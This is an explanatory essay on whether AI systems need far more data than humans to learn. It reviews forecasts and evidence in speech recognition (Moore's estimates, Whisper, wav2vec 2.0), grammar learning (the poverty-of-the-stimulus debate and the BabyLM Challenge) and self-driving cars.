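Roger Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, began by estimating how much speech people hear. Studies of young children suggested that they hear about 1,000 hours by the age of two. For adults, Moore assumed two hours of conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television a day, which comes to about 2,000 hours a year. He estimated that people hear roughly 10,000 hours by the age of ten, when they can recognise speech well. At 120 words a minute, that is 72 million words, which fits Frank's estimates of what children hear.

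He then looked at how machines improve with data. Researchers usually measure this by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

Lamel and colleagues had trained a recogniser for broadcast news on different amounts of speech:

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 26.4% |
| 17 | 25.2% |
| 28 | 24.3% |
| 76 | 22.4% |
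| 140 | 21.0% |

When Moore plotted the error against the logarithm of the hours, the points lay almost on a straight line. On such a line, every tenfold increase in data removes the same number of percentage points. Going from 8 to 140 hours is 1.243 tenfold steps, and the error fell by 5.4 points:

5.4 / 1.243 ≈ 4.34 points per tenfold step

Removing the remaining 21.0 points would take another 21.0 / 4.34, or about 4.834, steps:

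140 × 10^4.834 ≈ 9.6 million hours

Moore read about 10 million hours off his chart. He got about 3 million from a second set of results, for which Lamel and colleagues had checked the transcripts against captions, and 600,000 to 800,000 from a later study. These totals are 60 to 1,000 times the 10,000 hours a ten-year-old has heard, so Moore concluded that existing techniques would need "two to three orders of magnitude more data than a human being". He expected them to get 10–20% of words wrong if trained on only 10,000 hours.

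He inferred that collecting more data would not be a satisfactory solution and that the field needed methods that got more out of the data it had. In an earlier version, *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), he had called for "more structured models" and suggested that researchers might be wasting their data.

In *Reaching over the gap*, Scharenborg (2007) cited Moore's work and agreed that more training data was unlikely to bring machines anywhere near human performance. She reported that progress was levelling off below the human level, and that engineers hoped to find new models in research on how people recognise speech.

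### How the target changes the answer

Zero error is the wrong target, because people make mistakes too. Suppose we aim for 5%, which is about what a careful transcriber achieves on telephone calls between strangers. The error then has to fall by 16 points, or 3.683 steps:

140 × 10^3.683 ≈ 675,000 hours

That is one-fourteenth of the total for zero error. Reaching 10% error would take about 48,000 hours, less than five times what a ten-year-old has heard.

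The shape of the curve matters even more. A straight line eventually predicts an error below zero, so the real trend must flatten somewhere. If each tenfold increase in hours instead removes about 17% of the remaining error, the curve still fits all five measurements to within half a point, but it doesn't reach 5% until about 9 billion hours. The measurements only cover 8 to 140 hours, so we can't use them to determine which curve is right at a million hours.

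### Telephone calls and the dispute over parity

The recognisers Moore studied used hidden Markov models, which describe statistically how each speech sound varies. Later recognisers used neural networks for this instead. In 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on two sets of recorded telephone calls (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). In one set, Switchboard, strangers discuss a given topic, and in the other, CallHome, friends and relatives chat.

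IBM researchers disputed the claim a few months later. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) remeasured human performance and got a much lower error rate on CallHome.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Transcribers, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
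| Best transcriber, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft had added the calls to a commercial service's weekly workload without comment, to measure transcribers' everyday work. IBM's transcribers listened to each recording several times, and a senior colleague checked the results. Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, which made that test easier for machines. So the Microsoft system matched routine professional work, but careful transcribers were still much better on CallHome.

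Both systems had trained on only about 2,000 hours of speech, a fifth of what a ten-year-old has heard. Moore's line gives an error of about 16% for that amount of speech, although the line is for broadcast news. But unlike children, the systems had transcripts of all their training speech, and IBM's system also learned which words tend to follow one another from 560 million words of text, about eight times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard.

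Moore wanted a method that would change the slope of his line, but neural networks mostly seem to have lowered the whole line instead. When Xiong and colleagues increased one network's training speech from 300 to 2,000 hours, its error fell from 10.0% to 8.6% on Switchboard and from 19.2% to 14.8% on CallHome. Those drops work out to 1.7 and 5.3 points per tenfold increase in training speech, one below Moore's 4.3 and one above it.

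### Ten minutes of transcripts

Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 came closer to what Moore had asked for, because it learned mostly from recordings without transcripts. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, trained it in three steps:

1. A network turns the sound into a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds.
2. The training program hides about half of these lists. For each gap, the network has to pick the right content from 101 candidates, which forces it to learn how speech sounds fit together.
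3. The researchers then fine-tune the network on a small amount of transcribed speech, so that it learns to write down what it hears.

The system got 4.8% of words wrong on clear recordings of audiobooks after training on 53,200 hours of untranscribed speech and ten minutes of transcribed speech. With only 960 untranscribed hours, slightly less than Moore's figure for a two-year-old, it got 6.8% wrong. An earlier study had put human error on this test at 5.8%. Later methods made fewer errors with the same recordings. With 960 hours, ten minutes of transcribed speech and a simpler model of word order, wav2vec 2.0 got 9.1% of words wrong, and the successor described in *data2vec* (2022) got 7.9% wrong.

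These results don't show that the machine had learned to listen as well as a child. A language model trained on text helped it choose likely words, and people reading aloud are easy to understand. A version without a language model got 2.7% of words wrong on clear audiobooks but averaged 29.3% on 13 other sets of recordings, including meetings and telephone calls.

### Whisper and its 680,000 hours

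That comparison comes from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced OpenAI's Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet, many of them imperfect, and filtered out the worst. They used a standard network so that any improvement would come from the data. Without training on any of the test sets, Whisper equalled wav2vec 2.0's 2.7% error rate on clear audiobooks and averaged 12.8% on the other 13 sets. On 25 varied recordings, human transcription services beat it by a fraction of a percentage point.

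It is a coincidence that Whisper's 680,000 hours are so close to the 675,000 that Moore's line gives for 5% error. Only about 438,000 of Whisper's hours were for transcribing English, and Whisper's method and tests were different from Moore's. Moore's second set of results gives about 181,000 hours for the same 5%.

Radford and colleagues also trained medium-sized versions on parts of the data, which is a better check on Moore's line:

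| Hours of training speech, all languages | Average error on 12 English test sets |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The results are far from a straight line on Moore's kind of chart. The first fourfold increase in data cut the error rate by 16 points, while the last increase, of 12.5 times, cut it by one. Radford and colleagues suggest that the models may have been approaching human level, or may have been too small or too briefly trained to benefit from all the data.

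If each subset had the same mix of languages as the full dataset, the 13,621 hours used to train one version of Whisper included about 8,800 hours of English, close to what a ten-year-old has heard. That version's error rate of 14.4% is within the 10–20% that Moore predicted for that amount of speech, though on different tests. Under the same assumption, the version trained on 54,486 hours had about 35,000 hours of English, 3.5 times as much as a ten-year-old has heard. Its error rate was within a percentage point of that of the version trained on all 680,000 hours, so Whisper needed far less than the full dataset to transcribe English about as well.

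### Listening in noise

Noise is a harder test, and people were long thought to be much better than machines at handling it. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared recognisers with native speakers of British English on sentences that were hard to guess from context, played with static or pub noise. People beat wav2vec 2.0 and the smaller Whisper, according to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* (January 2025). Whisper large-v3, the latest large version, beat people in every condition except pub noise, where it was level with them.

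*Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) found a larger advantage for machines. Its 20 listeners got 85.6% of words right in noise, compared with 94.1% for a faster version of Whisper large-v3 and 95.0% for Nvidia's Parakeet. The older wav2vec 2.0 got only 70.2%. The listeners weren't professional transcribers, and they also did slightly worse than the machines on clean recordings.

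Machines and people make different kinds of transcription errors. When Patman and Chodroff's listeners missed something, they tended to write down fragments, while Whisper often filled the gap with a fluent but wrong phrase. Whisper can also get stuck repeating itself. In one of de Oliveira and colleagues' recordings, it produced so many extra words that its error rate exceeded 2,000%.

The table compares each system's training speech with the 10,000 hours that Moore attributed to a ten-year-old.

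| System | Hours of speech | Multiple of a ten-year-old's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, smaller data set | 960 | 0.1 | near human level on clear audiobooks |
| Microsoft's and IBM's systems | about 2,000 | 0.2 | disputed parity on telephone calls |
| wav2vec 2.0, larger data set | 53,200 | 5 | better than the human estimate on clear audiobooks |
| Parakeet | about 120,000 | 12 | better than 20 listeners in noise |
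| Whisper (2022) | 680,000 | 68 | close to professional transcribers |
| Whisper large-v3 | over 4.4 million | over 440 | level with or better than listeners in noise |

The systems that handle many kinds of speech have all been trained on more speech than a child hears. But Parakeet performed about as well as Whisper large-v3 in de Oliveira and colleagues' test after training on less than a thirtieth as much speech, so the gap between what these systems need and what a child hears may be much smaller than Whisper's training set suggests.

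### Was Moore right?

Moore was right that the field needed a new method. He was probably also right about the recognisers of his day, though nobody knows how they would have done with Whisper's data. The new method used neural networks, which learned much of what engineers had previously designed by hand. But it didn't come from studying human listeners, as Scharenborg had reported engineers hoped it would, and it wasn't more structured in the way Moore had wanted.

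His main mistake was to dismiss more data as a solution. He compared the hours of speech a machine would need with a human lifetime, but a machine can learn from millions of people's recordings at once. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite from Whisper, that large and varied data can be a powerful substitute for carefully prepared data and complicated training. Progress came both from networks that made better use of each hour and from the internet, which supplied far more hours.

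His estimate applied only to the techniques of the time, and he never said that machines would keep learning this slowly. He also gave no date. Microsoft made its disputed claim 13 years after his paper, and the result with listeners in noise came 21 years after it.

By 2026, the best recognisers made very few errors on ordinary speech. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports an error rate of 1.7% for the leading system on one index. Unusual speech still causes trouble. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that several dictation systems with error rates of at most 2.5% on normal speech left out 26–32% of whispered words. One of them left out only 5.7% after the researchers made the software that detects when someone is speaking less strict, so at least some of the omissions came from speech detection rather than word recognition.

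### Languages with little recorded speech

The argument holds up best for languages with little speech to collect. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper's performance across languages and found that error halved for every 16-fold increase in training data. On that trend, getting from 40% error to 5% takes three halvings, or 4,096 times as much data. Most languages in Whisper's training set had less than 1,000 hours of speech, while a child learns any of them from about 10,000 hours. Even for Arabic, Whisper large-v3 averaged 36.86% error on a public leaderboard in August 2025, which placed it third, according to *Arabic Little STT* (2025).

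Newer systems have narrowed this gap. 杨 (2026) reports in *微软最强转录 AI 模型* that Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2, released in September 2026, averaged 5.2% error over 60 languages, compared with 22.8% for Whisper large-v3. The error rates alone don't show whether the improvement came from more data or better learning. Sixty languages are less than 1% of the nearly 7,000 spoken worldwide. Baevski and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the vast majority of those 7,000 lacked the thousands of hours of transcribed speech that recognisers then needed.

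## Did it hold for language?

Linguists used a version of the efficiency argument long before language models existed. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language by general learning, so they must be born with part of it. Language models have since learned grammar without such built-in knowledge, but they trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears. When researchers limit the training text to the amount a child hears, the models still do worse than people.

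### The poverty of the stimulus

Consider how a child learns to turn a statement into a yes/no question. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" At least two rules fit this example:

1. Move the first "is" to the front.
2. Move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the second gives the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" But the first rule looks simpler, because it depends only on the order of the words. To use the second, a child has to recognise that "that is barking" is part of the subject.

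Children rarely hear sentences that would show them which rule is correct. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, and reports 0.22% in its own collection. Adults also seldom tell children which questions are ungrammatical. Yet from the age of about four and a half, children consistently follow the second rule.

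Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus generalises from such cases. What children hear fits many possible grammars, but they reliably arrive at the right one, so something else must guide them. He concluded that this is inborn knowledge specific to language. The last step is the most disputed, because a general way of learning might also favour the right rule, and other kinds of sentences might provide indirect evidence for it.

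Three claims tend to get mixed up in this debate:

1. Children need innate grammar.
2. A general learner cannot acquire grammar from text.
3. Machines will not use language well.

Only the third claim is a forecast about machines. The first could be true and the other two false, since a machine trained on trillions of words may not need the help that a child needs with 50 million.

### Gold's theorem

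People sometimes cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, from *Language Identification in the Limit*, as proof of the second claim. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. A learner sees grammatical sentences one at a time, in an order that eventually includes all of them, and guesses a grammar after each one. It succeeds if it settles permanently on a correct grammar after some finite time. Gold proved that if a class of languages contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, no learner can succeed for every language in the class and every order of sentences.

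A toy example shows why. Suppose the possible sentences are "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. The language might contain only the first few, or all of them.

1. Show the learner "a" again and again. It must eventually guess that "a" is the whole language, because that might be true.
2. Now add "aa" and repeat both until it guesses that the language has exactly two sentences. It must do so eventually, for the same reason.
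3. Keep adding sentences in this way. The learner will eventually see every sentence of the infinite language, but it will change its mind forever.

A learner that jumped to the infinite language early would avoid this, but would then be wrong whenever the language really was finite.

The theorem proves that a learner needs some restriction on the languages it considers or on how the sentences arrive, but not that the restriction must be a set of inborn grammatical rules. Gold suggested that language could still be learnable if the class of human languages were narrower or if learners received some hidden form of correction. In 1969 James Horning showed that a learner can succeed on a large class of grammars if sentences turn up at random with stable frequencies. In that case, the absence of a sentence that ought to be common is evidence that it is ungrammatical.

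Gold's result also has little to do with sample efficiency. It puts no limit on the number of examples and requires the learner to find exactly the right grammar, whereas a language model can write good English without ever converging on a single grammar.

### Chomsky and his critics on ChatGPT

In March 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull applied the argument to language models in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay in The New York Times. They contrasted a child, who develops a grammar from "minuscule data", with programs that consume hundreds of terabytes. They wrote that these programs can learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally well, and that the programs' predictions will always be superficial and dubious.

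The essay is mostly about how machines differ from people. It acknowledges that the programs are useful for some narrow purposes, such as helping with computer programming, and that general AI may come one day, but it gives no date. The closest it comes to a forecast is the word "always", which is hard to score because the essay gives no test for superficiality.

Steven Piantadosi replied the same month in *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language*. He argued that the models had learned to produce grammatical text without built-in grammatical rules, which Chomskyan linguists had considered essential. He acknowledged that the models had trained on far more language than a child hears. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald see the models as evidence that a general statistical learner can pick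 up a great deal of grammatical structure, but they don't think models can replace linguistic theory.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that none of this refutes the poverty of the stimulus argument, because models still need "inhuman amounts of data" to do consistently well on tests of grammar. They add that the models' failures when trained on less data don't prove innate grammar is necessary either.

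Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly defending different claims. A model trained on the internet is a counterexample to the claim that general learners can't acquire grammar from text. It is much weaker evidence about children, who learn grammar from a tiny fraction as much language.

### Impossible languages

Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text so that it worked like no known human language. In some versions, they shuffled or reversed the words. In another, they put the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural exactly four words after the verb, so using it required counting. They then trained a separate model with GPT-2's architecture on each version, using about 100 million words.

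The networks learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions. Random shuffling unsurprisingly hurt learning the most, because it destroys information that any learner would need. The counting rule is a better test because it keeps nearly all the information, and it had a smaller but noticeable negative effect.

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2025) repeated the exercise with more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases, GPT-2's network learned the real language and its impossible counterpart about equally easily. They also found no measure that reliably separated the real languages as a group from the impossible ones. Chomsky and his co-authors may therefore have been roughly right about this, at least for small networks. But a network that could also learn impossible languages could still learn English, so this difference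 from people is no reason to expect machines to use language badly.

### Training on what a child hears

A more direct test of Chomsky's argument is to train a network on the amount of language a child gets. *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (Yedetore et al., 2023) did this with 9.6 million words transcribed from conversations with children, then tested how the networks formed yes/no questions. The networks tended to follow the word-order rule that children reject.

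Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested rarer constructions in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*. One was the parasitic gap, as in "Which report did you file without reading?" The speaker can omit the object of "reading" only because the object of "file" has moved to the front. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on the same children's conversations scored barely above chance. Lan and his co-authors argue that such failures support Chomsky, because if a general learner can't get the rule from a child's data, children must bring something extra.

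This reasoning holds only if the networks are good examples of general learners. A better network might succeed on the same words, and these networks had only text, while children can also see people and objects.

Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of construction with a single method. Besides yes/no questions, they used:

- **islands**, phrases that a question word can't move out of, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong;
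- **reflexives**, where "The boy said the girl likes himself" is wrong;
- **"wanna"**, which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

For each construction, the researchers gave a model pairs of sentences and counted how often it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers filtered the 10-million-word and 50-million-word training sets below to remove all sentences that directly demonstrated the right rule for questions or reflexives. They did not filter the 100-million-word set. GPT-2 had the same kind of network but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

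| Construction | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

The scores at 10 million words are low, but all four are above chance, so the models had learned something about these rules from indirect evidence. This counts against the strongest form of Chomsky's argument. Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference.

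The results on yes/no questions support Chomsky most strongly. Training the model on ten times as many words brought no improvement, and it was close to guessing at 100 million words, about twice as many as a five-year-old has heard. GPT-2, which was trained on much more text, did much better on these questions. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every construction, including "wanna", which GPT-2 probably got wrong because the word rarely appears in its training data, which is mostly written language. Psychologists test children too differently for an exact comparison, but children seem to need far less data to learn most of these rules.

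To give the network a head start, the researchers also trained one version on nested brackets before any English, guided another with sentence diagrams, and limited a third to recent words early in training. These changes improved its grammar overall, but none helped consistently with the four constructions.

### The BabyLM Challenge

In the BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on as many words as a child encounters. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one 10 million. The organisers want to find more efficient training methods and to learn how people acquire language.

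The best-known of its tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model has to assign the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests cover general knowledge, keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, and answering questions after some fine-tuning. In 2025 the organisers added tests of how closely a model resembles people, such as whether the words it assigns a low probability are those that people read slowly.

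The table gives BLiMP scores. The human level and the scores up to 2025 come from Bazin and colleagues, and the 2026 score comes from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

| Learner | Round | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 2023 | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 2024 | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 2024 | 100 million | 86% |
| Standard GPT-2 network | 2025 | 100 million | 75% |
| Best English score by 6 May | 2026 | about 100 million | 80.75% |
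| Individual adults | | | about 90% |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than the standard GPT-2 network did with 100 million, so on this test a better method reduced the data needed by more than nine-tenths. GPT-BERT learns in two ways at once, by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. The comparison slightly overstates GPT-BERT's advantage, because the 2024 rules didn't limit how many times a model could go over its text. The 2025 rules set a limit of ten passes, which also applies to the 2026 entries.

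GPT-BERT gained five points from ten times as many words. If that rate continued, reaching 90% would take about 600 million words, or 12 times what a five-year-old has heard. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from two data points, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some constructions wouldn't improve at that rate. But a 12-fold gap is far smaller than the roughly 200,000-fold gap in total words between an adult and a leading model. Much of that larger gap reflects everything else the model learns.

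Progress slowed after 2024. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best new entry in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while a version of GPT-BERT retrained under the new rules averaged 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat GPT-BERT by only one point, 58.3 to 57.3. The winner used a method that mainly hides words the model predicts poorly.

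The most popular idea has been curriculum learning, which presents easy text before hard text, as parents and schools do. It hasn't produced consistent gains, and neither has training on text that resembles what children hear. Bazin and colleagues compared models trained on conversations with children and models trained on Wikipedia, and found no consistent advantage for either. They infer that the models and children learn in different ways.

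Adding pictures hasn't helped either. No entry that combined pictures and text beat the organisers' own models in 2024 or 2025, although the way the organisers supplied the pictures may be part of the reason. In 2025 the organisers also let a larger model give feedback on what the small model wrote. The winner of that track averaged 54.4, barely above the organisers' 54.1.

More computation sometimes helped. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong link between a model's score and the computation used to train it. The link was much weaker in the two text-only tracks after the challenge limited the number of passes over the training data.

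*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that winners of the first round did better on the contest's tests than Llama 2, a model trained on vastly more text, but that doesn't make them better language models overall. In 2025, some small models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP but were still behind it on tasks that require understanding a passage.

The 2026 round added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe the model that led this track when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They used a large language model to summarise the English training text and translate it into the other two languages. They also made their own model bigger and had it process single characters instead of longer tokens. Their model stayed within the word limit, but the large language model that prepared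 its text had been trained on far more words than any child encounters. The result therefore supports the claim that cleaner text helps, but it is weak evidence that a machine can learn from what a child hears.

### Babies in the news

In August 2026 several experts told MIT Technology Review that babies still learn language far more efficiently than AI does. Wilkins (2026) summarised their comments for Futurism in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. Michael Frank, the Stanford psychologist who estimated how many words children hear, said that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but "if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator."

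This was a summary of existing research by people who work on it, including by counting words and running the kind of experiment that BabyLM encourages. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2's network on 30 million words, and it chose the right sentence of two about 63% of the time. So it had learned some grammar, but choosing between two sentences is much easier than producing a sensible one.

Nobody knows why babies learn language so efficiently. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, presents a 2025 theory by Caroline Rowland and colleagues, who think it matters that children explore actively, use all their senses and talk with other people. Rowland suggests that machines may need a new design "from the ground up" to learn language as well as people do. BabyLM's disappointing results with pictures and feedback don't refute the theory, since looking at captioned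 photographs is very different from growing up in a family.

Some evidence suggests that models can follow part of a child's language development. In November 2026, the Russian science site N + 1 reported that a network trained on recordings of what infants heard over a thousand days gained vocabulary at a pace similar to children's (Кузнецова–Фантони, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*). But vocabulary is only one part of language, and the contest's hardest problems have been with grammar and understanding.

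### Learning quickly after pretraining

The gap looks very different if we count only the examples a model sees after pretraining. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt, usually between 10 and 100. GPT-3 could then add two-digit numbers almost perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time. It could also use an invented word in a sentence when given the word's definition.

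On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT, a smaller model fine-tuned on the full training sets, scored 69.0, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of the tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Brown and colleagues weren't sure whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples or recognising tasks from pretraining. Two-digit addition is common on the internet, so success at it can't settle the question.

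Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, makes a better test because it is almost absent from the internet. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. A person who knew no Kalamang studied the same materials. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the letters of a translation match a reference translation.

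| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Human learner | 51.6 | 57.0 |

A few months later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner, though it still did somewhat worse translating from Kalamang. The comparison is rough because there was only one human learner, but it shows a model learning a usable amount of a new language from a few hundred pages.

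It is less clear that the model learned from the book's explanations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the explanations from the book's translated example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit came from the examples. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on the same examples did about as well. The grammatical explanations helped little with translation, although a summary of the language's grammatical features helped with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical. The model still learned quickly, but perhaps more by matching patterns than by studying grammar as a person might.

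This kind of fast learning depends on a great deal of earlier slow learning. The organisers of the 2025 BabyLM round wanted to test models by putting instructions in their input, but had to keep fine-tuning them because 100 million words weren't enough for reliable in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the parts of a network needed for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is at least 25 times the contest's limit, but less than a thousandth of what a leading model is trained on.

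### Getting more from the same text

AI companies now have a practical reason to care about data efficiency, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens, close to the amount of language a person encounters in a lifetime.

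Making the model bigger and repeating the text eventually made it memorise the text and predict new text worse. The researchers fixed this by penalising large parameters about 30 times as strongly as usual. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the combined method could match the standard one with 5.17 times less data.

That figure is a projection for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, so nobody could supply the compute to reach it. Even the experiments used a lot of compute for so little text. The largest single model had 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times as many as the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest. Running the result can take less compute, because the researchers trained one model to imitate the group. It was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

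Another approach is to have the model write more training text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Zitong Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in the training text and trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first. They used it to produce a large new collection, then trained on both the original and the new text. With a 3-billion-parameter model and the same amount of training computation, this gave roughly half the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. Writing the new documents takes extra computation.

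A third idea is to train first on data that isn't language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly change according to the states of their neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), models learned to predict such grids for 164 million tokens before they read any text. This step takes little compute, and the models then reached a given level on text up to 1.6 times as fast and were up to 6% better at predicting it by the end of training. A BabyLM entry, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), also started with artificial patterns, but scored only 72–78% on the grammar tests in the three languages.

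These gains matter to a company running out of text, but they are small compared with the gap between people and machines. If the fivefold saving carried over to a leading model, a 200,000-fold gap in words would shrink only to about 39,000-fold.

### Scoring grammar and usefulness

| Claim | Grammar | Useful language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | True | True from scratch, much smaller after pretraining |
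| Persistence | Mostly right so far | Right from scratch, wrong for some new tasks |
| Necessity | Wrong | Wrong for languages with plenty of text |
| Delay | No date to score, but a long wait | Wrong, if "always superficial" meant not useful |

For grammar, the efficiency gap has narrowed on broad tests such as BLiMP but hardly at all on yes/no questions. It remains after four rounds of a contest designed to close it, though the entrants had university-sized budgets. The necessity claim still failed, because GPT-5.4, trained on huge amounts of text, handles even the constructions that linguists chose as the hardest to learn from examples.

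Whether children have innate grammar remains open, and the answer would not change that result. The experiments with small data sets do suggest that children have some advantage over today's networks, which could be innate grammar, a better general way of learning or the experience of talking with people.

Slow learning may well have contributed to the wait. GPT-2 appeared 54 years after Chomsky's 1965 book *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, and researchers needed a large supply of digital text and the computers to process it before they could train it. A network that learned grammar from 50 million words would have needed much less of both. But the networks of earlier decades were also worse in other ways, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the whole wait.

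The necessity claim is most plausible for languages with little written text. Bazin and colleagues describe a collection of child-appropriate training text in more than 45 languages, with only a million words for some of them. A child growing up with one of those languages would hear a million words within months, while a model has to get most of its ability from training on other languages.

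## Did it hold for driving and robots?

A language model can make a billion mistakes in training without hurting anyone, but a car that learns on public roads can injure people, and a robot that learns to wash dishes breaks plates. Slow learning should therefore do more harm here than in language or games. Self-driving cars took much longer than their developers promised, but robotaxis now provide over half a million rides a week and injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do. It is not yet clear whether slow learning will limit robots that handle objects.

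### Twenty hours of practice

Yann LeCun has compared cars with teenage drivers for years, but the point of the comparison has shifted. In *Learning From Observation*, looking ahead to 2020, LeCun asked how people learn to drive fairly safely in 20 hours when programs that imitate human drivers need hundreds of thousands of hours and reinforcement learning needs millions. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) repeated the comparison and added that even the best automated cars drove less reliably than people. Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, reports a narrower claim from February 2026, that no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old can. In November, LeCun responded to Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived by saying that even fully self-driving cars didn't exist yet, according to the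 Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy.

| Date | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2020 | Machines need thousands of times more practice | The way of learning |
| February 2022 | The same, and automated cars are less reliable than people | Both |
| February 2026 | No car can teach itself in 20 hours | The way of learning |
| November 2026 | Fully self-driving cars don't exist | The skill |

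The claims about learning have held up. Nobody has shown a car learning to drive from 20 hours on the road, even with a childhood's worth of general experience first, which Byrnes proposed as a fairer test. But these claims would still be true if robotaxis drove everywhere, so they are no reason to think robotaxis won't. The claims about the skill could turn out false, and may already have, depending on what "reliably" and "fully" mean. LeCun set no date for either. He used the comparison mainly to argue for research on world models, which learn to predict what will happen next.

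Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and about one year to drive the next 10 million. So it had driven roughly 20 million miles by around the time it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. At 25 miles an hour, that is 800,000 hours, or 40,000 times the teenager's 20 hours.

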